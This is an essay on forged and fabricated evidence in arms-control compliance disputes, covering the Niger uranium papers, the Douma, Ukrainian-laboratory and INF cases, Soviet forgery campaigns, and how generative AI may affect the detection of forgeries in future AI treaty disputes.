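# Forged and fabricated evidence in arms control disputes and future AI treaty disputes

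## What counts as forged evidence and where it enters a compliance dispute

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to give up certain weapons or keep them below a limit. A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a state has broken that promise. The accuser usually can't freely visit the places in question, so it relies on whatever evidence it can get, such as a defector's account, a copied document, a satellite photograph, a soil sample or sensor readings. Sometimes somebody has made that evidence up. Forged papers and invented testimony were both part of the case that the United States made against Iraq before invading it in 2003.

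Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request, now makes some fakes cheaper to produce. States may also come to dispute AI itself. Any treaty limit on the most powerful models would invite accusations that someone was secretly exceeding it, and those accusations would also need evidence.

### How a charge travels

In principle, an accusation of noncompliance follows a fixed sequence. An intelligence service collects material or receives it from a defector. The service reports to its government, which decides whether to believe the report and whether to say so. The government takes the matter to an inspectorate, if the treaty has one, and the inspectorate's member states may refer it to the UN Security Council. The public can hear about the accusation from ministers, journalists or leakers at any stage.

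The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is one of the two inspectorates that matter most. It sends inspectors to check that states have declared all their nuclear material and are not diverting it to weapons. The inspectors and their director general report what they find, and a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states decides whether a state has failed to comply and whether to report it to the Security Council.

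The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts inspections and investigations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons. Its technical staff establish the facts, and the member states decide whether a state is in breach and what to do about it, through a 41-seat Executive Council and a conference of all parties.

The Security Council can impose sanctions on any state or authorise force against it. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto these decisions, so a charge against one of the five, or against a close ally of one, often leads to no Council action.

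Real disputes seldom follow the order on paper. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) traces three of them in a paper on Russian disinformation. On 7 April 2018, gas cylinders fell on the Syrian town of Douma and killed between 40 and 70 people, according to CSIS. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, the day the OPCW's fact-finding mission arrived in Douma. In its final report, published on 1 March 2019, the mission found evidence of chlorine but none of nerve agents. The punishment came more than ten months before that finding, and in the meantime there was no final official account to counter competing stories. The mission was also not responsible for determining who had dropped the cylinders. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia, China and Syria against, to create a team that could do so, and in January 2023 that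 team named the Syrian air force.

In the second dispute, by contrast, the claims were made publicly before they reached the institutions. From October 2021 Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. Russia held an informal meeting of Security Council members in April 2022, then called a formal consultation among the treaty's parties, which CSIS notes closed that September without a formal conclusion. In November the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation, which only Russia and China supported.

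The third case never reached an outside judge. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and declared a violation in July 2014. Because the evidence came from secret intelligence sources, Washington gave no concrete public explanation until November 2018. Moscow argued in the meantime that the lack of public proof meant it was complying. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

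CSIS takes the American side in all three disputes, and it concedes that nobody can easily measure how much disinformation changes policy. But its sympathies do not change the sequence of events, which is what matters to a forger. A false item can enter at any of these stages. It probably does most harm at the first, because each later office tends to receive a summary rather than the original evidence. A desk officer may know that a report rests on one man whom no colleague has met, but that fact may not reach a minister who reads a one-page digest. The summaries lose the provenance, the record of where the evidence came from and who handled it.

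### Five ways evidence can be false

1. Invented testimony. A human source reports things that never happened or that he or she never saw. Such a source is a fabricator. An Iraqi engineer with the code name Curveball described mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist.
2. A forged document, which appears to come from someone who did not write it. The Niger papers purported to record a sale of uranium to Iraq.
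3. An altered or generated picture, recording or set of data. Independent analysts found signs of editing in satellite images that Russia released after a missile brought down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Material that an AI model has produced or changed, or synthetic media, belongs in this group.
4. A staged object or sample, where the thing is real but somebody has arranged it to suggest an event that did not happen. According to Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998, officials prepared false infection sites in North Korea to support the charge that American forces had spread disease there.
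5. Genuine material with a false date, place or meaning. The Ukrainian laboratories existed and had American money; what Russia added was the claim that they made weapons.

"Forgery" properly covers only the second and third of these, but people often use it for all five. This causes trouble when somebody asks an expert to "check whether it's forged", because a check that catches one kind will miss another. Image analysis may show that someone pasted a missile launcher into a field, but it will find nothing wrong with an unaltered photograph of a launcher that stood in that field two years earlier, or in a different country. A laboratory can identify the plague bacillus in a sample without knowing whether an aircraft or a technician put it there.

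The fifth kind deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it needs no skill and leaves no trace in the item. The Ukrainian case shows that it is also hard to rebut. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency did pay for work in those laboratories, on biosafety, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, so a flat denial would have been false and an accurate answer took a paragraph. The agency published fact sheets and videos, but CSIS judges that they spread less widely than the accusation and carried less weight because they came from the accused agency.

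### Who fakes, and why

The accusing state is the obvious suspect when evidence is forged. It may want to win support for sanctions or a war, create an excuse to leave a treaty, or simply damage an opponent's reputation. It may also believe its own charge and fabricate the proof it lacks, as police officers have planted evidence on people they thought guilty. Because of this, an accusation can be true even when some of the evidence for it is fake.

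False evidence can come from a third party that gains from the dispute. Kerr, a researcher at the US National Defense University, warns in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* of covert campaigns by "third-party spoilers" as well as by the parties themselves. A neighbour may want its rival isolated, or exiles may want the accused government removed. The Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group that wanted Iraq's government removed, steered defectors with false stories towards American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

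Some people fake evidence for personal rather than political reasons. Intelligence services pay for secret information and rarely get their money back if it proves false, which attracts sellers who fabricate it. The middleman who peddled the Niger papers wanted money. A defector may want asylum or a new identity, and may have noticed which stories interest his interviewers.

The accused state also has reason to produce counter-evidence. The Soviet Union carried on a huge biological weapons programme after signing the ban in 1972, disguising it as civilian medical research. Kerr recounts how it invented other explanations for deadly outbreaks caused by accidents at its facilities, and led international inspectors on "Potemkin tours" of premises dressed up for their visit. An accused state or its protector can also target the inspectors, as Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, did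 when it tried to hack the OPCW in 2018.

Kerr argues that only great powers could run large operations of this kind during the Cold War, and that digital tools have since made them faster, cheaper and open to more actors. This seems right for propaganda and pictures, but less obviously so for staged samples, which still require somebody to obtain the material and put it in place.

The government that presents false evidence is often not the one that made it. The American officials who relied on Curveball did not make up his claims. Many observers took the officials' sincerity as a reason for confidence, but it had no bearing on whether he was lying. Anyone weighing a piece of evidence has to ask who had a motive to fake it at every earlier stage, as well as whether the official presenting it seems honest.

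### Authentic, true, and proof of a violation

People tend to confuse three questions in these disputes. Is the item authentic, meaning that it is what the presenter claims and nobody has changed it? Is its content true? Does it prove a violation? An authentic item can contain false information, and true information may not prove a violation. Showing that an item is not authentic also settles less about the other two questions than people assume.

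| Item | Authentic? | Content true? | Proof of a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Niger papers | No | No, the sale they described did not take place | No, but Iraq could still have sought uranium in some other way |
| Records of Curveball's interviews | Yes, he did say those things | No | No |
| Records of US funding for Ukrainian laboratories | Yes | Yes | No, the treaty allows protective and medical research |
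| OPCW samples from Douma | Yes | Yes, they pointed to chlorine | Evidence that someone used a chemical weapon, but not of who did |

The first row causes the most confusion. The forgery of the Niger papers did not by itself settle whether Iraq had sought uranium. A forged item gives no support to the charge, so a careful judge sets it aside and weighs the remaining evidence. Treating the exposure of a forgery as an acquittal is a mistake that benefits a guilty state. Officials make the opposite mistake at least as often. When their key document is exposed as a forgery, they insist that the charge was true anyway, without asking how much of their confidence came from the document.

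The second row matters for anyone who relies on document examination. Every stamp, signature and date on an interview record can be genuine even if the man interviewed invented his whole account. Authentication establishes that an item is what its presenter claims and that nobody has changed it, so it answers only the first question.

States can agree on the first two questions and still disagree on the third. By 2017 Russia no longer denied that its disputed cruise missile existed, but it denied that the missile could fly the forbidden distance. An authentic photograph of the missile on its launcher would have proved nothing that Russia disputed, so the two sides argued instead over flight-test data that the United States did not want to publish.

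### What international rules on AI exist

The third question has no answer yet for AI, because there is hardly anything to violate. As of late November 2026, no international agreement in force limited the training of AI models.

The nearest thing to a binding treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in September 2026 only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on computing power. It would create a conference of parties that could interpret the text and follow its application, but would not be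 a court or a sanctioning body.

In November, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with a vote of the full Assembly due in December. The resolution covers sharing the technology and preventing monopolies but expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Such Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, also ended in November with no binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the participants agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, but any one of the forum's 128 countries can block a decision.

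The United States and China have made more progress in talks on AI than in written commitments. At their September summit they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the warning channel was still not working, according to Reuters (cited in VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The accord in that headline is a ten-country agreement to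 protect supply chains, and it does not restrict what anyone may build.

On 19 November in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. If one side accused the other of breaking it, they would first have to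 argue about what they had agreed.

Two other sets of rules are not international limits on AI, though they resemble them. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and its promises come from the companies, not from foreign governments. American export controls, which the Commerce Department tightened again in November, restrict which AI chips China may buy. A Chinese firm that evades them breaks American law but no promise made by China.

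A dispute over prohibited AI training is therefore still hypothetical. It would need a treaty limiting the size of training runs, in which many chips compute for weeks or months to produce a model. The limit might be set in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations engineers count to measure a run's size. It would also need a body with the authority to receive complaints and send inspectors. President Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and at the Security Council in September the American representative rejected global governance of AI while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. Predictions about how fake evidence would fare in such a dispute have to draw on nuclear, chemical and biological cases, which have involved actual treaties, inspectors and fakes.

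## Checking a document of unknown origin: the Niger uranium papers

The Niger papers described a deal for Niger, a West African country that earns most of its export income from uranium, to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake a year. Yellowcake is a concentrate made from uranium ore, and it needs much more processing before it can be used in a reactor or a bomb. The CIA estimated that 500 tons would eventually be enough for about 50 weapons. A Security Council resolution barred Iraq from buying yellowcake, so a genuine contract would have been strong evidence of a violation.

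### From Rome to Vienna

A journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* brought copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A source had offered them for publication at a price of 15,000 euros, and the journalist wanted the embassy to say whether they were genuine. The embassy passed copies to CIA officers, who did not keep them or send them to headquarters because the State Department was getting a set.

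A nuclear analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) was suspicious almost at once. He thought the stamp of Niger's embassy in Rome looked "funky". Another paper in the bundle described a military campaign against the major powers, run from that embassy by a group of countries that included both Iraq and Iran. He found this "completely implausible", and because that paper bore the same stamp as the uranium papers, he doubted the whole bundle.

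INR offered copies to the other agencies at a meeting on 16 October. A CIA officer apparently took a set and filed it in a vault, where the agency's inspector general later found it. On 13 January 2003 the INR analyst wrote to colleagues that the purchase agreement was probably "a hoax". The CIA's nuclear analysts then realised they had never seen it, and got copies on 16 January. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

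According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the IAEA asked for the evidence immediately after 19 December 2002, when the State Department accused Iraq in a fact sheet of hiding "efforts to procure uranium from Niger". The agency received the papers on 4 February 2003, 47 days after the fact sheet and almost four months after they had turned up in Rome. On 3 March it told the American mission in Vienna that they were forgeries. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were "unfounded".

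ElBaradei said only that "a number of States" had supplied the papers. Some press accounts have since named the United States and others Britain, but official records point to the United States. Four days after ElBaradei spoke, CIA analysts wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that the US had given the IAEA the documents the month before. The official British review of prewar intelligence, led by the retired civil service chief Lord Butler, found that Britain learned only in early 2003 that the United States had them. The blog post *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005) reproduces the review's passages on uranium.

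The CIA analysts made another mistake about the documents' provenance, writing that a foreign government had provided them when the embassy had received them from a journalist. A foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA reports about the same deal a year earlier, and by March 2003 the agency seems to have confused those reports with the documents.

### The check, step by step

The IAEA had only electronic copies, so it could not test the paper or ink. It took 27 days to formally conclude that the documents were not authentic, but the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from the official American inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, suggests that the experts recognized this much sooner. Anyone with a suspect document and some diplomatic access could repeat most of their checks. I would add only one step to the IAEA's, the third below, which American officials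 carried out.

1. Compare the papers with genuine letters from the same offices. The IAEA obtained correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government and compared form, format, contents and signatures. The papers had a flawed letterhead, odd stamps, misspelled words and forged signatures.
2. Check every name, title, date and law against public records. The papers gave people and government bodies the wrong titles. The text of the agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision as its authority, and it mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Press accounts added that one letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before.
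3. Ask whether the deal was physically and commercially possible. This work came from American officials. A French-led consortium controlled Niger's two mines, one of which had flooded, and 500 tons was about a sixth of the country's yearly output. Iraq also already had 550 tons of uranium, under IAEA seal and inspection.
4. Get the accused state's account before showing it the papers. Iraq told the IAEA on 7 February that its ambassador to the Vatican had visited Niger in February 1999 to invite the president to Baghdad. At that point the IAEA had given Iraq no details from the papers, so Iraq could not fit its story to them. The agency then read extracts from the ambassador's travel report and interviewed him.
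5. Limit the conclusion to what the check has shown. The IAEA told Butler's review that it could not demonstrate that Iraq had never sought uranium. It had no indication of an attempt since 1990, and it offered to follow up any new evidence.

The second step takes the least effort, since a calendar was enough to expose the wrong weekday. The reliability of the first depends on where the genuine letters come from. Niger had denied the sale, and a government that had made one could send inspectors doctored samples to make an authentic contract look forged. Letters that embassies or companies received before the dispute began would be safer.

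The third step persuades few people who already believe the charge. INR had been making these objections since 2001, and a CIA analyst recalled that he and his INR counterpart "agreed to disagree". The analyst had a point, because a state buying uranium secretly may well choose a route that looks unlikely.

Generative AI mainly weakens the second step. A forger with a language model and a search engine could easily get the weekday and the ministers right, and perhaps the statute. A document that passes this check therefore deserves less trust than it would have in 2003, although one that fails is as suspect as ever. The first step becomes more valuable because the house style of a ministry is harder to copy when its letters are not public.

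### Why the agencies missed it

The Silberman-Robb Commission called the papers "transparently forged", but many people who relied on them had never looked at them. In February 2002 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service with what was supposed to be the "verbatim text" of the agreement. When the papers themselves appeared in October, CIA analysts assumed they would add nothing and did not ask for copies.

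Retyping a document removes its letterhead, stamps and signatures, so analysts who had only the text could not have checked those, though they could have checked the dates and names. The foreign service's reports already gave the wrong weekday for a date, and two of the seven Nigerien officials they named did not hold the posts given. But those two were junior, and even an INR analyst who had just served in the US embassy in Niger noticed nothing wrong. The State Department's translators finished on 7 February, after the president's speech, and their version lost some of the signs of forgery.

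The amount of detail also persuaded people. When the first report arrived in October 2001, analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Energy Department rated the deal merely "possible". The longer second report impressed the CIA and DIA analysts far more. The US embassy in Niger noted that the officials' names closely matched the real ones, but that the report put yearly uranium production 1,000 tons too high. Detail is easy for a forger to add, and it helps an examiner mainly by providing more statements to check.

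Nobody at the CIA treated the papers as urgent, because the agency's case that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme rested on a purchase of aluminium tubes. In early October 2002, before the papers surfaced, the agency had persuaded the White House to cut the uranium claim from a presidential speech, arguing that the evidence was weak. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was besides the tubes. One analyst said that he "ratcheted" down his threshold and included uranium again.

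INR's written dissent was little help to readers of the October 2002 national intelligence estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, because an editing change had left it about 60 pages from the passage it disputed.

### One source that looked like several

Circular reporting happens when information from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like separate confirmation each time. The CIA issued three reports on the Niger deal between October 2001 and March 2002. All three used information from the same foreign service but identified it only as a foreign government service. The Arms Control Association notes that the service was widely reported to be Italian. The CIA later concluded that this information was based on the forged papers.

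| Apparent confirmation | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| Three CIA reports, 2001 to 2002 | One foreign service, relying on the forged papers |
| DIA assessment, February 2002 | The second of those CIA reports |
| French official's statement that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, November 2002 | The same forged papers, as Washington learned on 4 March 2003 |
| US Navy report of uranium for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin, November 2002 | A separate tip; an American officer saw only bales of cotton, though he had no radiation detector |
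| Fax found with a Somali businessman | A shipping arrangement that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger |
| Earlier reports of an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 | A real visit, with no record of talks about uranium |

The first three rows are circular reporting, and a report that copies another doesn't make it more likely that the deal took place. The Benin tip and the fax were independent of the papers but nearly worthless as evidence. The DIA still cited both to the secretary of defense on 8 March 2003, the day after ElBaradei's speech, as grounds for doubting the IAEA.

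CIA analysts noticed that the second report matched what they already knew of the ambassador's 1999 visit, and counted this in its favour. But whoever wrote the papers could also have known of the visit. If a forger builds a story on a real event, confirming the event is no evidence for the part he invented.

Shared mistakes are the best clue to circular reporting. The Silberman-Robb Commission inferred that the CIA's February 2002 report derived from the papers because it contained the same errors. Copies of one text will usually repeat a mistake such as a wrong weekday, which two honest observers of a real contract are unlikely to make in the same way.

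Asking an allied service about its source is less reliable. On 3 February 2003 the CIA asked one service to confirm that its information on a Niger deal had not come from another service. The service answered the same day, saying its information was of "national origin", but it sent no copy of any contract. An analyst who gets only an assurance like this should probably treat the allied report as one more copy of the same information until someone shows otherwise.

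When a document is discredited, agencies also have to withdraw the reports that repeated its claims. In April 2003, when American forces were already in Iraq, the CIA recalled two of its three reports and reissued the third with a warning that it might contain fabricated information.

### What the inquiries concluded

The US Senate Intelligence Committee, in its *Niger Conclusions* (2004), judged that analysts could reasonably suspect Iraq of seeking uranium from Africa until the papers arrived in October 2002. It blamed the CIA for then not trying to get copies, and both the CIA and the DIA for missing "obvious problems" once they had them. Silberman-Robb reached a similar verdict in harsher words, calling the failure to review the papers "a major failure of the intelligence system".

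Butler's review found the British claim "well-founded" on the intelligence of the time. The government's September 2002 dossier had stated that Iraq "sought" uranium from Africa, without claiming that it had bought any. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and several sources indicated that they had gone to acquire uranium. There was separate intelligence about the Democratic Republic of Congo. Britain did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment, so in Butler's view the forgery did not undermine it.

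That last inference is weaker than it looks. The CIA circulated the text of the papers in February 2002 without having the papers themselves, so the date on which Britain received copies doesn't show whether any of its sources had drawn on them. Two British MPs, Jones and Smith (2004), raised this point in *The 'uranium from Africa' claim* before Butler reported. A parliamentary committee had disclosed that Britain had two sources, one of them documentary and still under investigation. The government said that the forgeries did not affect the other source, but refused to describe it. The MPs also quoted an IAEA spokesman, who said in May 2004 that the agency had received nothing that appeared to have any basis other than the forged papers.

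Butler's team saw intelligence that outsiders have not seen, and its sources may have been independent. The strongest public evidence for the British claim comes from Ibrahim Mayaki, a former prime minister of Niger. He told an envoy sent by the CIA in 2002 that he had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He changed the subject, so he never found out. However, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, and the CIA wrote in June 2003 that it no longer had enough other reporting to believe that Iraq had. Overall, the public evidence is against the British claim but does not disprove it.

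Nobody has officially established who made the papers. The Senate committee left the question to the FBI, which was investigating, and in March 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission still found it unclear who had forged them and why. The commission put some further findings about a possible source in a classified footnote. The middleman who offered the papers for money may not have been the forger. The CIA never learned how the foreign service had obtained the text it passed on in 2002.

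## Recognising a state's forgery campaign: Soviet fakes about Western weapons

The Niger papers came from a middleman who wanted money, but during the Cold War the Soviet Union and its allies routinely forged Western documents and gave them away. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called such deceptions "active measures". An examiner facing a service like this can compare a suspect document with its earlier fakes, an advantage the IAEA lacked in 2003.

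### How the KGB made a forgery

The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (April 1983), a note on forgeries, describes how the KGB produced them. Either KGB headquarters in Moscow or the residency, the KGB's station in the target country, could propose a forgery, and the two developed it together. The KGB's leadership or one of two offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee then approved it, depending on how sensitive it was. Specialists made the document under the active-measures section of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, which the Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* (1987) calls Service A. Any agent could deliver the forgery, but the head of the residency's active-measures group controlled the operation.

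The planners expected the supposed author to deny the document at once, but calculated that a denial would never quite undo the effect of the first news stories.

In February 1982 the US International Communication Agency, as the US Information Agency (USIA) was then called, wrote a field manual on these forgeries for its posts abroad. A copy is in *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library. According to the manual, roughly three or four forgeries were discovered each year between 1945 and 1975, and about twice as many a year from 1976. Most major ones took months to prepare, though one fake diplomatic cable took only two weeks. Some were entirely invented and others were altered genuine documents. The most troublesome mixed false pages with real ones, which an intelligence service can do because it also steals documents.

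### The forgeries about weapons

The "holocaust papers" were a mixture of this kind. They purported to be American war plans listing nuclear targets on the territory of America's own allies in Western Europe. The Norwegian magazine *Orientering* published them in 1967, and by 1983 they had resurfaced more than 20 times. In June 1980, around the time Britain announced where it would base American cruise missiles, they began arriving from the London area as a pamphlet called "Holocaust Again for Europe". City councillors in Graz, Austria, were still asking questions based on them in December 1982.

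According to the Reagan Library manual, at least some of the papers were plans that an American sergeant, Robert Lee Johnson, had passed to the Soviet Union before his conviction for espionage in 1965. Neither the manual nor the State Department's note identifies which pages were real, probably because doing so would have confirmed secret plans. As a result, a journalist with the pamphlet had to accept or reject all of it on the word of the government accused in it.

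Two other forgeries used the name of Joseph Luns, NATO's secretary general. In June 1978 Belgian newspapers received photocopies of a letter in which Luns supposedly told the American ambassador to NATO that Belgium's defence ministry was listing journalists who opposed the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation. NATO immediately called the letter a forgery. The Belgian weekly *De Nieuwe* printed it a month later without mentioning NATO's statement, and a Dutch daily picked up the story in August.

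In April 1982 the same weekly published a forged letter from Alexander Haig to Luns, dated 1979, just before Haig gave up command of NATO's forces. The letter discussed a possible nuclear first strike and proposed "action of a sensitive nature" to "jolt the faint hearted" in Europe. By 1982 Haig was the American secretary of state, and crowds were demonstrating against new nuclear missiles. The forger began the letter "Dear Joseph", but Haig normally wrote "Dear Joe".

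In April 1979 newspapers in Naples received a forged letter on the notepaper of the US embassy in Rome, with the signature of its defence attaché, Captain William Green. It denied rumours that chemical and bacteriological weapons at a nearby American base had killed 80 infants. By denying the harm, it implied that the base held such weapons, which the United States says was false. Two leading Italian papers carried the letter. Communist governments had accused the United States of germ warfare since the Korean War, but a reader who distrusted their propaganda might still have believed an American officer's awkward denial.

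### The eight warning signs, and what a language model does to them

The State Department's note lists eight signs that a document may be forged. The table pairs each with a case from the note, the field manual or a September 1983 State Department report in the Reagan Library's *Active Measures* folder. Timing is the only sign for which the record has a suspicious coincidence rather than an error.

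| Warning sign | Case | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing: the document arrives anonymously | A fake Northrop letter offering fighters to South Africa, despite the embargo, came in an envelope with too little postage for overseas mail | Remains, though an upload needs no stamp |
| Cover letter: an untraceable sender explains his outrage | The letter sent with the 1978 Luns forgery closely resembled one sent with a fake of 1976 | The sender is still untraceable, but a model can write a fresh letter each time |
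| Format: small departures from official practice | A memo on NATO exercises gave its address as "APO 163", when Army post offices had five-digit numbers | Mostly goes, if the forger has genuine samples |
| Language: stilted or translated phrases | A supposed American firm cited the approval of "competent bodies", a Russian term for the security services | Goes |
| News value: inflated secrecy or famous names | A fake army field manual bore a "Top Secret" stamp that was wrong for it | Remains, though a model may suggest a likelier stamp |
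| Timing: the document suits a current event | A fake Commerce Department memo on a gas pipeline reached journalists just before the June 1982 Versailles summit | Remains, and faster work makes good timing easier |
| Photocopies: nobody can examine an original | The forger put new text under the letterhead and signature of an American firm's circular | Remains, since a PDF or screenshot also hides the original |
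| Content: vague claims that feed existing suspicions | A rare checkable claim, that UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick had given a certain speech, was false: she attended the conference but did not speak | Remains, and a model can help remove checkable slips |

Forgers who use a language model can avoid the wording mistakes that came closest to proving a forgery. An American company would hardly have invoked "competent bodies", and an embassy official would not have called assassinations "wet affairs", as a fake memo from the US embassy in Nigeria did in 1983. The remaining signs are weaker because a real whistleblower may also send copies anonymously, explain why, and choose a moment when people are paying attention. In February 1898, amid tension over Cuba, a New York newspaper printed a stolen letter in which Spain's minister in Washington called President McKinley weak. Manning recounts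 in *Document Forgery* that the letter was genuine and the minister resigned. The remaining signs are a reason to investigate a document, but anyone who treats them as proof of forgery will dismiss some genuine documents.

Format errors will not disappear. The KGB collected letterheads and signatures for its forgers to copy, and a modern forger would need something similar, such as a stolen email archive. Even then, some details, such as what an office filed under a given number, exist only in the issuing office, and an AI model could not supply them. A fake Pentagon press release on the Falklands war had the number 217-82, but the real No. 217-82 was about contracts. A fake cable on President Reagan's democracy programme had the number of a real one about a visa case in Shanghai. The weakness of checking against the issuing office's records, as with the letters from Niger's ministries, is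 that the office usually belongs to the accused government.

The cover letter sent with a forgery may become more dangerous. The Reagan Library manual notes that recipients of mailed forgeries had no chance to ask questions. With a language model, an invented sender could answer questions by email for weeks, in character and in good English. A source's willingness to answer emails should therefore be treated as weaker evidence that the source is real than it once was.

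### Forgeries that the supposed author never sees

The KGB intended some forgeries for newspapers but sent others privately to a few officials, hoping to change their minds about an ally. Manning calls the private ones "silent" forgeries and thinks they can do the most damage, because the supposed author may never learn of them and so never deny them.

In late 1978 or early 1979, several members of the Belgian cabinet received a letter in the name of an American air force colonel, Allen Heard, stating that the United States would fly Chinese weapons and military advisers to Zaire. The Belgian government was suspicious, did not publish the letter and made inquiries. *Psywar By Forgery*, a CIA article on fakes of the 1950s, describes a document that the East German intelligence service delivered only to the French government. In it, an American seemed to recommend support for nationalist groups.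 The CIA thought the document was convincing enough to have done real damage if the forgers had not typed it on the same machine as some of their other fakes.

Nobody knows how often silent forgeries worked, because the record includes only those that were eventually discovered. It leaves out any that a recipient believed and kept secret.

The simplest defence is to ask the supposed author. In the 1980s officials in a Latin American country asked the Americans about a memorandum that appeared to carry Reagan's signature and proposed an inter-American military force, and the Americans quickly showed that it was fake. But recipients have reasons not to ask, since the document portrays its author as hostile and the sender may say he would be killed if exposed. A ministry can instead compare the document with letters it already holds from the same office. Inspectorates also risk accepting a forgery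 when a government gives them intelligence in confidence, because the accused state can't point out errors in a document it has never seen.

### Exposing forgeries, and whether it worked

In 1981 Dennis Kux, a career diplomat in the State Department's intelligence bureau, formed the Active Measures Working Group to answer Soviet disinformation. Its members came from the CIA, USIA, the Defense and Justice Departments and other agencies, according to the group's report *Soviet Influence Activities* (U.S. State Department, 1987). *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), a study for the US National Defense University, describes how the group operated. American posts abroad sent in suspect documents, analysts compared them with earlier cases (the CIA kept a computer database of forgeries), and the group published what it could prove without secret sources.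 Fewer than 20 officials worked on it part-time.

Under confidential guidance accompanying the field manual, press officers shown a suspect document by a journalist were to ask for a delay, obtain the document with its cover letter and wrapping, and send the exact text to Washington. They were not to list too many of its errors, since the forgers would learn from them. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a verdict given without reasons. The State Department published its eight signs a year later anyway.

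The group traced its best-documented forgery by making one copy of a letter different from the rest. In 1985 Herbert Romerstein, a USIA specialist on disinformation, wrote to an American general about an earlier forgery. A Czechoslovak diplomat asked for a copy of the letter. Romerstein gave him one with the word "copy" at the top, then made all other copies from a version with that word underlined. In August 1986 the *Washington Post* received a letter in Romerstein's name about a supposed campaign to exaggerate the deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The word "copy" at the top was not underlined, as on the diplomat's copy. The diplomat denied any part in the forgery but admitted having sent his copy to Prague. The *Post* ran a story about the forgery instead of the supposed campaign.

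There is fair evidence that such work made editors more careful. An Austrian publication checked a forged document with the US embassy in Vienna, and the Austrian press then reported it as disinformation. In 1985 an Italian journalist dropped a story about a forged letter to Chile's president on the day he asked the US embassy about it. A few days later another Italian news service ran the story, then published an exposé of the forgery.

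Schoen and Lamb also credit the group with influencing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. From 1983 newspapers friendly to the KGB had claimed that the American military created the AIDS virus as a weapon, and the Soviet press later made the same claim. In October 1987 Gorbachev complained angrily to Secretary of State George Shultz about the group's latest report, which debunked the claim. Three days later the Soviet Union promised to disavow it. But Washington had also refused to cooperate on AIDS research while the story continued, and Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty. Schoen and Lamb concede that he might have reached the same decision without the group.

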